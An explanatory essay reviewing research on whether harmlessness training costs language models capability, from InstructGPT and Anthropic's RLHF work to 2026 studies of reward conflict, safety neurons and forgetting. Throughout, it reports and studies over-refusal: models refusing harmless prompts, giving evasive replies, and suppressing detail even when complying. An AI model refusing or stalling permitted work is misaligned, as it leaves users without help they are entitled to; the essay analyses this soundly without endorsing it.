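# Does Training AI Models to Be Harmless or Ethical Make Them Less Capable?

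## What does it mean for harmlessness training to cost capability?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these networks into assistants that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They also train the models to hold back in some situations, for example by refusing to give a bomb recipe, warning someone off a dangerous plan, or considering people outside the conversation. Since 2021, researchers have been testing whether this training makes the models worse at other tasks. They call any such loss an alignment tax, where "alignment" means getting an AI system to act as people intend. They mostly measure capability by scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for marking the answers.

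### How developers train an assistant

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its older model GPT-3, is a well-documented early case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a sequence of training stages that later developers have kept and added to.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network processes a large body of text, mostly from the internet, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters (internal numbers) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. This stage gives the model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computation. GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while the final reinforcement learning stage for the largest InstructGPT model took 60. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in one day at 10^15 operations a second. A pretrained model only continues text, so it may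 follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort.

In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts and the developer trains the model to imitate those answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts.

Reinforcement learning from feedback trains a model on scores instead of examples to imitate. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. The difference between the rewards of two answers gives the log odds that a person prefers one to the other. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model limits how much the language model can exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers have since added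 rewards that do not depend on human preferences, such as whether a program passes its tests.

All training after pretraining is called post-training. Developers can train for harmlessness at any point in it, through the demonstrations, the rankings, or a separate round of safety fine-tuning on a model that already works as an assistant.

### What post-training aims at

Most released assistants are HHH models, Anthropic's term for models that are helpful, honest and harmless. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) calls an AI aligned if it has all three qualities. A helpful model clearly attempts the task and asks for any details it's missing. An honest one gives accurate information and is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory output, politely refuses to assist with dangerous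 acts, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. Askell and colleagues expected these aims to conflict, most plainly when a user wants help with something that would hurt someone else, and thought the best behavior would be a compromise.

Instruction-following training includes little or no training for harmlessness. OpenAI borrowed the terms "helpful, honest, and harmless" for InstructGPT, but the contractors who produced the training data put helpfulness to the user first, even when the user asked for something harmful. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. The resulting model mostly followed users' instructions, even when doing so could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

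Developers train a helpful-only model to comply with every request, including harmful ones. They often do this to test for dangerous abilities, because an ordinary assistant would refuse the test questions. Instruction-following training doesn't push a model to comply with every request, so a model with only that training may still occasionally refuse a harmful one.

"Harmlessness" covers several behaviors that affect performance in different ways. A model that refuses a task doesn't complete any of it. A model that moralizes, by commenting on the ethics of a request or adding warnings, can still complete the task in full. Moralizing won't lower its score if only the final number is checked, though it might annoy a person rating the answer. Weighing harm to third parties changes how a model does a task it has accepted. For example, an agent told to cut a firm's delivery costs might reject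 the cheapest schedule because it has drivers skip their rest breaks. That lowers the agent's score only if the test rewards the harmful option. A single answer can show one of these behaviors without the others. InstructGPT's contractors recorded "gives harmful advice" and "expresses moral judgment" as separate yes-or-no labels, so an answer that moralized and then gave a working recipe for poison would get both.

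### The tax depends on the reference model

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* has the plainest definition. Leike, one of the two leads of the InstructGPT team, says there is a performance tax on a capability when the unaligned pretrained model scores Z on it and the aligned model scores less than Z. He keeps this apart from the money and staff time that alignment takes, and from the delay before release. The wiki entry LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* puts developer time, computing and performance under the one term, so two people can use it and mean different things. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the performance version as a difference, which in words is:

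tax = score of the reference model − score of the aligned model

Both scores have to come from the same tests. A positive number is a loss and a negative number is a gain, which is the possibility named in the title of *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024). Some definitions rule out a gain. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a sacrifice of general performance that safety fine-tuning "inevitably" brings, but only measurement can show whether there is a loss. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) point out in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that earlier work used "safety tax" only for a loss of reasoning ability, and they call the overall loss of usefulness "safety cost". The narrow sense of "safety tax" is more useful because it leaves "alignment tax" free for the general case.

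Choosing the baseline is harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with value-laden training scores 0.78 on some test. Its pretrained ancestor scores 0.55, a helpful-only version scores 0.80, and an instruction-following model built from the same ancestor with the same amount of computation scores 0.76. The tax on the same model is then −0.23, 0.02 or −0.02, depending on which of the three is the baseline.

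If we compare a harmlessness-trained model with its pretrained version, we attribute everything post-training did to harmlessness, and much of that is learning to answer questions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but they preferred the same InstructGPT model's answers only 71% of the time when OpenAI's researchers put a few worked examples in GPT-3's prompt.

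A helpful-only model is a closer reference for the harmless model, since both can hold a conversation. But developers often make the helpful-only version by training a finished assistant further, and academic groups often make theirs by editing a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. Either step can lower the reference's scores, which makes the capability lost to harmlessness training look smaller than it is.

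People usually want to know what model the developer would have had if the same training effort had gone into doing what users ask. Testing this requires a comparison with an instruction-following model trained with the same amount of compute. This comparison is more expensive than the others because someone has to train a second model just for it.

Researchers do not always measure capability loss against the reference model they define. Sun and colleagues' equation uses the pretrained model as the reference, but their experiments add safety training to Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Meta and Alibaba had already trained as assistants. Such experiments can show how much capability one more stage of safety training removes, but not how much alignment as a whole removes. Sun and colleagues also caution that a loss may come from the choice of data, the optimizer settings,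 badly calibrated refusals or the sensitivity of the benchmark, so the difference between two scores is not enough to identify the cause.

### Lost ability and declined tasks

A model can score lower because it has become worse at the tasks or because it attempted fewer of them. If the grader gives a refusal zero, the score splits into two factors:

score = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy on attempted tasks

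Suppose a helpful-only model refuses nothing and gets 0.80 of the tasks right. A value-trained version refuses 5% of the tasks and gets 0.82 of the others right. Its score is 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.779, an apparent loss of about two points, although its accuracy on attempted tasks rose by two. Better accuracy would have added 0.020 if the model had attempted everything, and the refusals then took away 0.05 × 0.82 = 0.041. With a refusal rate below about 2.4% the value-trained model would have come out ahead. (All this assumes that the tasks it refused were no harder than the rest, which is often doubtful.)

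The full figures separate two problems, lost ability and refusals on harmless tasks, or over-refusals. Someone who sees only 0.80 against 0.779 will probably conclude that the training made the model less able. A developer can try to train away over-refusals, but lost ability may need a different training method. Nearly all refusals on a test of ordinary programming are mistakes, but the developer may have wanted the model to refuse on a test of weapons knowledge.

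The second factor can also fall without any loss of ability when a model answers but leaves things out. Yoon and colleagues tested for this in four open models, the largest of them Qwen2.5-72B, by comparing each with a copy whose weights had been edited to remove the refusal mechanism. They used harmless prompts that sound dangerous, 100 from each of three test sets in each of six languages, and GPT-5-mini picked the more helpful answer in each pair. Refusals accounted for most of the loss in helpfulness on the test set closest to the safety boundary, but for little of it on the other two. When both versions answered, a second AI judge most often based its preference on how usable and complete the answers were. The researchers conclude that safety training suppresses detail even when the model complies.

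The measure is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the unaligned copy, so two equally good models would score near one half, not zero, unless the judge can call a tie. It is more reliable for telling which model does better than for telling by how much. Because the original and its copy share nearly all their weights, the measure mostly detects help that the original withholds, on prompts selected to make it do so.

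### Why a tax would matter

If a safety measure makes a model perform worse, customers can switch to a competitor's. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a technique with a high tax might not be adopted, which would give future developers a reason to leave highly capable systems unaligned. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes the same point about safety techniques in general, and counts the difficulty of implementing them as part of the tax. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use models through an API can switch easily. As an example, he cites OpenAI's launch of DALL·E 2 with more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had. The safeguards made some legitimate uses harder, and the rivals were more widely adopted, though he notes that the products also differed in other ways.

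Leike also proposed measuring the tax as the extra computation the aligned model needs, when it is used, to get back to the reference score. If it always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, the extra computation averages 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which counts the first answer as extra.) The same tax matters more in some uses than in others. For AI systems that do alignment research and face no competition, he thought a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable.

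Some years earlier, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper who moved from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center, had turned this worry into a requirement that an aligned AI be competitive with an unaligned one. He argued that the further aligned systems fall short of unaligned ones, the more pressure everyone is under to give up on alignment and accept the risk.

Some people argue that an AI can meet this requirement more easily if it only does what is wanted by its principal (the person or organization it acts for) than if it has ethical commitments of its own. The argument relies on a narrow definition of alignment. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly thinks its employer prefers them to oranges is still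 aligned. An aligned AI may also make moral mistakes, because working out what is right is a separate problem. Christiano grants that "trying" and "what the operator wants" are imprecise when the definition is applied to a machine.

The argument is then roughly that a rival without safety training does whatever work its owner finds useful, and an AI that pursues only its principal's wishes aims at the same work. Nothing in its goal leads it to decline a job or do one less efficiently, so if it falls short of the rival, the training method must be the cause. An AI with commitments of its own will sometimes turn down profitable work, or spend effort to avoid harming someone the principal does not care about. Its developer must also decide what those commitments are. Seth Herd makes this last point in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), where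 AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system about as able as a person across most kinds of work. Herd argues that aiming at instructions avoids having to specify human values precisely and stably, and lets people treat the system as a collaborator in keeping it aligned as it grows more capable. In a later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he considers the approach both harder and more likely to be used than he had thought, and describes it as already developers' main target in practice.

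AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates alignment proposals on whether they would be ready in time, what they would cost and how well the resulting system would perform. It rates training state-of-the-art systems to have human values as very good on performance and fairly good on cost. The approach is weaker on time, because such training is probably harder to get right than the alternatives and would therefore take longer to get working.

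## What did the first comparisons find, from 2021 to 2023?

Anthropic's 2021 comparison involved no harmlessness training. Askell and colleagues wrote a 4,600-word prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate, and put it before each input to the model. They measured the tax as the score without the prompt minus the score with it. A long prompt takes up space in the model's input and adds computation every time the model runs, so they also trained the prompt's effect into the model, a method they called context distillation. The new model learns to predict an ordinary text X as the original model does after reading the prompt C. The training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the original model's P₀(X | C) and the new model's P(X).

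They tested seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. For HumanEval and QuixBugs, two tests of writing short Python functions, they used models with extra training on Python code. The prompt significantly lowered the smaller models' scores on these tests and noticeably raised those of the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. On Lambada, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, the prompt and its distilled form both lowered scores slightly at every size. That loss deserves little weight, because changing the format of the Lambada questions moved the scores much more than the prompt did.

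The prompt contains no example of a refusal, although models that received it often avoided harmful behavior anyway. So the experiment measured how acting as a courteous assistant affected capability. The results also include any effect of the change in format, since the researchers rewrote the test questions as a dialogue whenever they used the prompt. Askell and colleagues concluded that large models lose little capability this way, and warned that more intensive methods might cause a larger loss.

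### Small models lost and large models gained

A few months later, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used the more intensive method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train models of the same seven sizes. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two answers at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one, which the reward model then learned to score lower.

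The researchers compared the resulting models with plain pretrained ones on seven benchmarks: Lambada, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), HellaSwag (picking a sensible continuation of a text), OpenBookQA, TriviaQA and two sets of school science questions called ARC. Models below about 10 billion parameters lost accuracy, and the paper calls these losses "severe" alignment taxes. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than the plain ones on everything but TriviaQA when the prompt had no worked examples, and about as well when it had some. For large models, the researchers' answer to whether alignment training compromises capability was "an almost-categorical no".

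The gain is smaller than that phrase suggests. The plain models caught up when given worked examples, so the training probably taught the large models mostly to recognize what kind of answer a question calls for, which a few examples can also teach. Bai and colleagues write that a model that followed instructions perfectly should do as well without examples as the plain model does with them, and that theirs were very far from this. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, RLHF closed a little under half of the gap between the plain model's scores with and without examples.

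The programming results fit this reading. The team took models already fine-tuned on Python and gave them the same RLHF, with feedback data that contained almost no code. Small models got worse at HumanEval and large ones got better, even after a search for the best sampling settings for each model. But adding a couple of coding examples to the prompt raised the score of the code model without RLHF slightly more than RLHF did. When the researchers put buggy code in the prompt, which usually makes a model write worse code, RLHF gave no advantage.

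The dividing line at 10 billion parameters may also not hold generally. Nearly all the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models were learning from text unlike their own. The researchers also listed the answer options in the multiple-choice questions, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones, and they call the sudden jump this produces on some tests "arguably misleading". Results can also differ by measure. On a set of good and bad Stack Overflow answers, the RLHF models were better than the code models they came from at telling popular answers from unpopular ones, but worse at predicting the text.

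These benchmark comparisons all measure post-training as a whole, because they compare a model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness with one that had no assistant training. Most of the paper's results rest on 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, so over two thirds of the feedback was about helpfulness. The helpfulness training could account for the entire benchmark gain, and the averages would look the same if harmlessness training added nothing or slightly lowered the scores.

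### Abilities lost during reinforcement learning

OpenAI met losses in the same year. After RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues found that their models did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (two tests of answering questions about a passage), on HellaSwag and on translation from French to English. They called this an alignment tax. To reduce it they mixed ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning, so that each model maximized

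objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

The first average is over customers' prompts x and the model's answers y. The reward model's score is r, π is the model in training, π_SFT is the supervised model it started from, and β sets the penalty for moving away from π_SFT. The second average is over texts z from the pretraining data, and γ sets how much weight the objective gives to still predicting them well. When γ is zero, the objective is plain RLHF.

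The extra term reduced the losses on every dataset, and on HellaSwag the model overtook GPT-3. It still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, on translation and on a later version of SQuAD. Adding the term made little difference to how often contractors preferred the model's answers. Increasing β instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

We can learn almost nothing about harmlessness from this result because, as Bai and colleagues pointed out at the time, InstructGPT had no harmlessness training. The drop in performance came from instruction-following training, or from reinforcement learning on a narrow set of prompts. It is also unclear how much the drop mattered to customers. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that classification and question answering made up about 18% of what customers used the models for, compared with about 57% for open-ended writing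 and brainstorming, so a loss on SQuAD affected only a small part of that use.

It is unclear why OpenAI had to correct for losses in capability while Anthropic's large models gained capability without mixing pretraining data into their training. The two teams used different models, reward models and benchmarks, and OpenAI's training had a supervised stage that Anthropic's lacked.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) tracked the abilities of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, during RLHF. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined. The paper treats this as forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. The team tried several simple remedies, including stopping early and restricting the update to a small number of added parameters.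 These reduced the loss of ability but also lowered the reward, which was the training's measure of alignment.

Model averaging gave a better exchange. It takes the weights from before and after RLHF and mixes them:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

The averaged model is the old model at α = 0 and the fully trained one at α = 1. Values in between can keep much of the reward while recovering some of the lost ability, and the team improved this trade-off by choosing a different α for different layers. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) moved the mixing into training. At each step, its method combines the reinforcement learning update with the change in weights that supervised fine-tuning had made earlier. In the paper's experiments, this gave higher rewards and lost less ability than averaging after training.

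The experiment on OpenLLaMA-3B varied how long the model trained for reward but not how much of that reward concerned harm, so it cannot show whether training for harmlessness caused any of the forgetting. The model was also small, with three billion parameters, which is well inside the range where Bai and colleagues found losses. They warned that alignment work on small models alone could mislead anyone who extrapolated it to larger ones.

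### GPT-4 before and after post-training

In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI compared a much stronger model, GPT-4, before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of its exam collection. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% across all the exams, and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training did not substantially change the model's capability.

The average hides large movements in both directions:

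| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US chemistry olympiad, local section 2022 | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| AP Biology | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

Some of these differences are probably noise. The two AP Biology scores match 59 and 58 right answers out of 60, and on an exam of that length a score near 50% has a standard error of about six points. Few of the individual differences would be statistically significant, so they are weak evidence that RLHF helps with chemistry or hurts with art history. The average difference across exams is less noisy.

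The comparison still leaves out the tasks where post-training should matter most. OpenAI did not compare the two models on free-response questions, because its method of generating those answers probably favored a model that follows instructions. Multiple-choice exams are also unlikely to trigger refusals. Safety was only one part of GPT-4's post-training, which covered everything needed to make an assistant. The near-zero overall difference could therefore mean that a gain from instruction-following offset an equal loss from harmlessness training, or that neither had any effect.

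The same report does record one loss, in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The pretrained GPT-4 was highly calibrated, and post-training made it less so. Askell and colleagues had counted calibration as part of honesty, so by Anthropic's definition this is a loss of alignment as much as of capability. The released model's confidence was still informative. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that among answers to US medical licensing questions to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96%, 93% were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar confidence. That test did not include the pretrained GPT-4, so it does not show how much post-training had reduced calibration.

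### Helpful-only against helpful-and-harmless training

A less quoted part of Bai and colleagues' paper has the comparison closest to the question about harmlessness. They also trained models on the helpfulness data alone, with the same method. Crowdworkers chatted with these models and the ones also trained for harmlessness, and chose the better answer at each turn. When the crowdworkers judged only helpfulness, they preferred the helpful-only model, which was also far easier to provoke into harmful answers. Bai and colleagues accept that helpfulness and harmlessness are in tension, and expect that "caution may cut into model performance on the margin".

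This result comes from judgments of answers in conversation. The team did not compare the two models on the seven benchmarks, so the difference could reflect lower ability or more caution. Some of it was certainly caution. In an earlier phase of the project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure.

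The researchers trace this to their data. A model can score very well on harmful requests by replying that it can't answer, which takes little skill. Being helpful is harder to learn, so training pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness still had room to improve. Because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two answers, the data showed the model what to avoid but not what a good reply to a dangerous request looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to act more like a hostage negotiator, explaining its objection and trying to talk the person out of the request. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in training.

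A second test in the same paper gave the opposite result. The team hired professional writers to compose both sides of model conversations, then had crowdworkers compare the writers' replies with those of the two models. Crowdworkers chose the helpful-and-harmless model's reply over the writer's 56% of the time, and the helpful-only model's reply over the writer's 51% of the time. The researchers attributed the reversal to the writers' prompts, which differed from ordinary crowdworker conversations and were in many cases, they thought, easy. The harmlessness data may therefore have caused no visible loss of helpfulness on easy, harmless requests.

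Bai and colleagues also measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness inside the reward models. They kept the amount of training data fixed at 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of each kind. A reward model trained only on helpfulness data did significantly worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained only on harmlessness data did significantly worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer. Larger reward models handled a mixture better. When the researchers gave harmlessness errors ten times the weight of helpfulness errors, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model. These results are for the reward models, not the assistant, but they are a reason to expect the conflict to shrink with size.

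A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), aimed to remove the evasive answers. The team started with a model trained with RLHF only on helpfulness data, then trained it to be harmless using a constitution instead of people's harmlessness ratings. For comparison, they trained another model on human feedback about both helpfulness and harmlessness. The constitutional models were less evasive at a given level of harmlessness. They more often engaged with a harmful request and explained their objection. So at least part of the helpfulness lost in the earlier paper came from how Anthropic had collected its harmlessness data.

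Of all the comparisons from these years, this design isolates harmlessness best, because the reference is a working assistant that differs only by the harmlessness stage. But it again measures crowdworkers' opinions of conversations, so it doesn't show whether the harmlessness stage made the model worse at mathematics or programming.

### How later work cites these results

Researchers have used this small group of papers to support opposite claims. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the alignment tax as a loss on other language tasks that comes with better preference scores, and cites Askell, Bai and Ouyang together for it. Only Ouyang's result fits that description without qualification. A prompt improved Askell's large models on code, and RLHF improved Bai's large models. The paper's own experiments also concern helpfulness, measuring how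 well models still follow instructions on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks, after training on hand-designed rewards. The loss was worse when the rewards no longer treated different kinds of query differently.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment can make models more capable, quoting Bai and colleagues on large models and adding that GPT-4 is far more useful than its pretrained version. Few people would dispute that, but OpenAI measured a difference of 0.3 points between the two versions on exams, and both comparisons cover post-training as a whole. A commenter on the post doubted that harmlessness training contributed to the gain, and none of the experiments above can settle whether it did.

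The 2021–2023 results are decent evidence that a large pretrained model can be turned into an assistant without losing much benchmark accuracy, and that RLHF can damage some abilities if nothing is done to protect them. The evidence on harmlessness alone consists of crowdworkers' preferences between a few Anthropic models. These show that harmlessness training made the models worse in conversation, by an amount that depended heavily on the training data.

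The models also differ greatly from those of 2026. Apart from GPT-4, whose size OpenAI did not publish, they had between 13 million and 175 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues capped each answer at 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, during most of their training. The tests mostly required a letter, a word, a short passage or a single function. Current assistants write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. They also use tools and work through tasks with many steps, where one refusal or lapse partway through can spoil the result.

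## Why might training for harmlessness interfere with other abilities?

Harmlessness training is meant to change how a model answers a fairly small share of requests, so it isn't obvious why it would make the model worse at translation or programming. Researchers have suggested that the training data may reward opposite things, or that new training may change weights that older skills depend on. A more abstract explanation represents safety and capability as directions inside the network and calculates the loss of capability from the angle between them. These explanations predict losses in different areas, and only some of them involve ethics.

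### Conflicting rewards

Bai and colleagues had already found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness data was worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied the same conflict in small open models. They used the public version of Anthropic's data, which comes in a helpfulness part and a harmlessness part. They trained one reward model on each part and a third, mixed model on both. They repeated this with three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2 (the largest has 1.7 billion parameters) and with three random seeds, which made 54 reward models. Each learned by minimizing the average of

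−log σ( r(p, y⁺) − r(p, y⁻) )

Here r is the model's score, p is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer people preferred, and y⁻ is the one they rejected. The logistic function σ turns log odds into a probability.

The researchers then tested whether each reward model gave the better answer the highest score. Mixed models often did worse than models trained on a single objective. On a set of dangerous requests that an assistant should refuse, harmlessness-only models scored the refusal higher 96% of the time, compared with 42% for mixed models.

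However, the single-objective models did not always do best on tests of their own objective. The helpfulness-only models did best on tests of over-refusal, which the paper counts as harmlessness tests. The harmlessness-only models did best on adversarial tests of helpfulness, where the worse answer looks better. On one such set, written by hand, they picked the right answer 65% of the time, against 21% for the helpfulness-only models. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deceptive answers. A simpler explanation is that these models mark down anything that looks helpful, which would raise their scores on adversarial tests and lower them on ordinary ones. On the easy part of AlpacaEval, an ordinary test of instruction following, they gave the better answer the higher score only 18% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

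Something similar complicates the main result. XSTest contains harmful prompts that a model should refuse and harmless prompts with alarming words that it should answer:

| Training data | Right on prompts to refuse | Right on prompts to answer | Mean of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

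Each single-objective model does best on one half of the test because it comes close to always refusing or always complying. Only the mixed models can often tell the two kinds of prompt apart, which is what a developer needs. They score lower than the best single-objective model on each half, but that does not make them worse reward models overall.

The loss may also shrink as models get larger. On held-out comparisons from the training data, the smallest SmolLM2 mixed model scored about 6 points below the average of the two single-objective models of the same size. The gap was 4 points for the middle size and 1 point for the largest. GPT-2 showed no such trend, but Bai and colleagues also found that larger reward models handled a mixture of objectives better.

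Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict inside the networks. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes on the way to its output. They picked out the 10% of neurons that were most active on each kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. Setting the shared neurons to zero in the mixed models lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Doing the same to the neurons specific to one objective lowered scores by about one point at most.

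They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-objective model into the mixed one. On harmlessness tests, the two sets of copied activity usually shifted the results in opposite directions. On helpfulness tests, the measure of agreement between the two shifts was close to zero, so the evidence for a conflict there is weak.

A conflict in the reward model affects the assistant only indirectly, by giving it a poorer signal to learn from. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for a conflict in the assistants themselves. They trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters on different sets of preferences, and ranked neurons by how much training changed their activity. The rankings for safety and helpfulness were similar to each other, but much less similar to those for reasoning and for extracting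 information from text.

The team then ran the safety-trained model but replaced the activity of about 15,000 neurons that mattered for both safety and helpfulness with their activity in the helpfulness-trained model. The model's answers became more helpful and less safe, according to two separate reward models. The reverse swap made a helpfulness-trained model safer and less helpful. The training method could only turn existing neurons up or down, which may have forced the two objectives to compete for the same ones. The researchers say they don't know whether the result holds when training can change every weight.

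If this is the main mechanism, harmlessness training should make answers less helpful in conversation but affect mathematical ability much less. The mechanism would explain why crowdworkers preferred Anthropic's helpful-only models, but not why InstructGPT got worse at translation without any harmlessness training.

### Overwriting

All of a network's skills use the same set of weights, and training on new data changes those weights without accounting for the effect on skills that the data do not exercise. Suppose a model has two weights and answers an input (x₁, x₂) with w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With the weights (1, 1), it correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). We now train it to give 0 for the input (1, 0). The second weight has no effect on this input, so training changes only the first and stops at (0, 1). The model has learned the new task, but it now gives 1 instead of 2 for the old input.

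The weights (0, 2) would have worked for both tasks. Training didn't reach them because the old input was no longer in the data. If we put it back, training on both inputs together finds (0, 2). OpenAI had roughly this aim when it mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. The conflict between rewards is harder to remove. If the target for the input (1, 0) were 0 in one dataset and 2 in the other, no weights could fit both.

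Model averaging, the remedy in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, presumably works by undoing part of the overwriting. How much a model forgets also depends on how it learns the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning where both reached similar performance on a new task, and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities significantly better. Forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model from its original behavior, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. They argue that, among the many ways of solving a task, reinforcement learning tends toward the one closest to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away.

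The likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, which it was already fairly likely to give. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) cites research that attributes the effect to this use of the model's own answers rather than to the explicit penalty for drifting that developers often add. It also mentions a simpler remedy for supervised fine-tuning, which is to take smaller training steps.

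If forgetting does depend on this distance, then harmlessness training should do more damage to a model that seldom refuses to begin with. Suppose that a model refuses some type of request 1% of the time and training raises this to 99%. Treating each reply as either a refusal or an answer, the divergence is

0.99 ln(0.99 / 0.01) + 0.01 ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 4.5

For a model that already refused half the time, the same formula gives about 0.6. This extrapolates from a comparison of training methods and leaves out the number of prompts and the wording of the refusals. But it suggests one reason the same safety data might harm one model and barely affect another.

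### Overlapping training data

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, study the reverse of harmlessness training. They start from an aligned model and ask how much safety it loses when someone fine-tunes it for a task such as coding. One way to limit the damage is to add some safety data and minimize

loss on the task data + λ × loss on the safety data

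where λ sets how much the safety data count. The capability gap is the amount by which the model's loss on the task data exceeds the lowest loss possible. The paper proves that

capability gap ≤ λ × Σ D(x) × KL( safety answers to x ‖ task answers to x )

The sum covers only prompts x that occur in both datasets. D(x) is how often x occurs in the safety data, and KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose λ is 0.5, shared prompts make up 2% of the safety data, and the divergence on each of them is 4.5. The gap is then at most 0.5 × 0.02 × 4.5 = 0.045. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero, so the safety data create no gap.

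Refusal datasets and sets of algebra problems almost never share prompts, so the theorem, read literally, implies that refusal data should not hurt algebra at all. The theorem assumes that the model can learn whatever answers the two datasets contain, and it considers the best solution when the model trains on both together. In the two-weight example, that amounts to assuming that training finds (0, 2). The theorem doesn't cover overwriting, which occurs when the model trains on the new data after the old and stops at (0, 1).

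The second strategy in the paper uses no safety data and instead keeps the weights close to those of the aligned model. The safety loss can then rise by at most the permitted distance times a constant that limits how quickly that loss can change near the aligned model. In the experiments, this kept the alignment loss low, but the model improved less at the new task than it did with safety data mixed in.

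Those experiments used Llama-2-7B. The team first trained it on Orca, a set of general instructions answered by GPT-4, then fine-tuned it on other datasets with λ between 0.1 and 0.9. A higher λ preserved more of the Orca behavior and left a larger capability gap. The gap was smallest for a dataset of code edits, which has little in common with Orca, and larger for Alpaca, which also consists of general instructions. This supports the idea that overlap matters, although the overlap here was in subject matter, while the theorem is about identical prompts.

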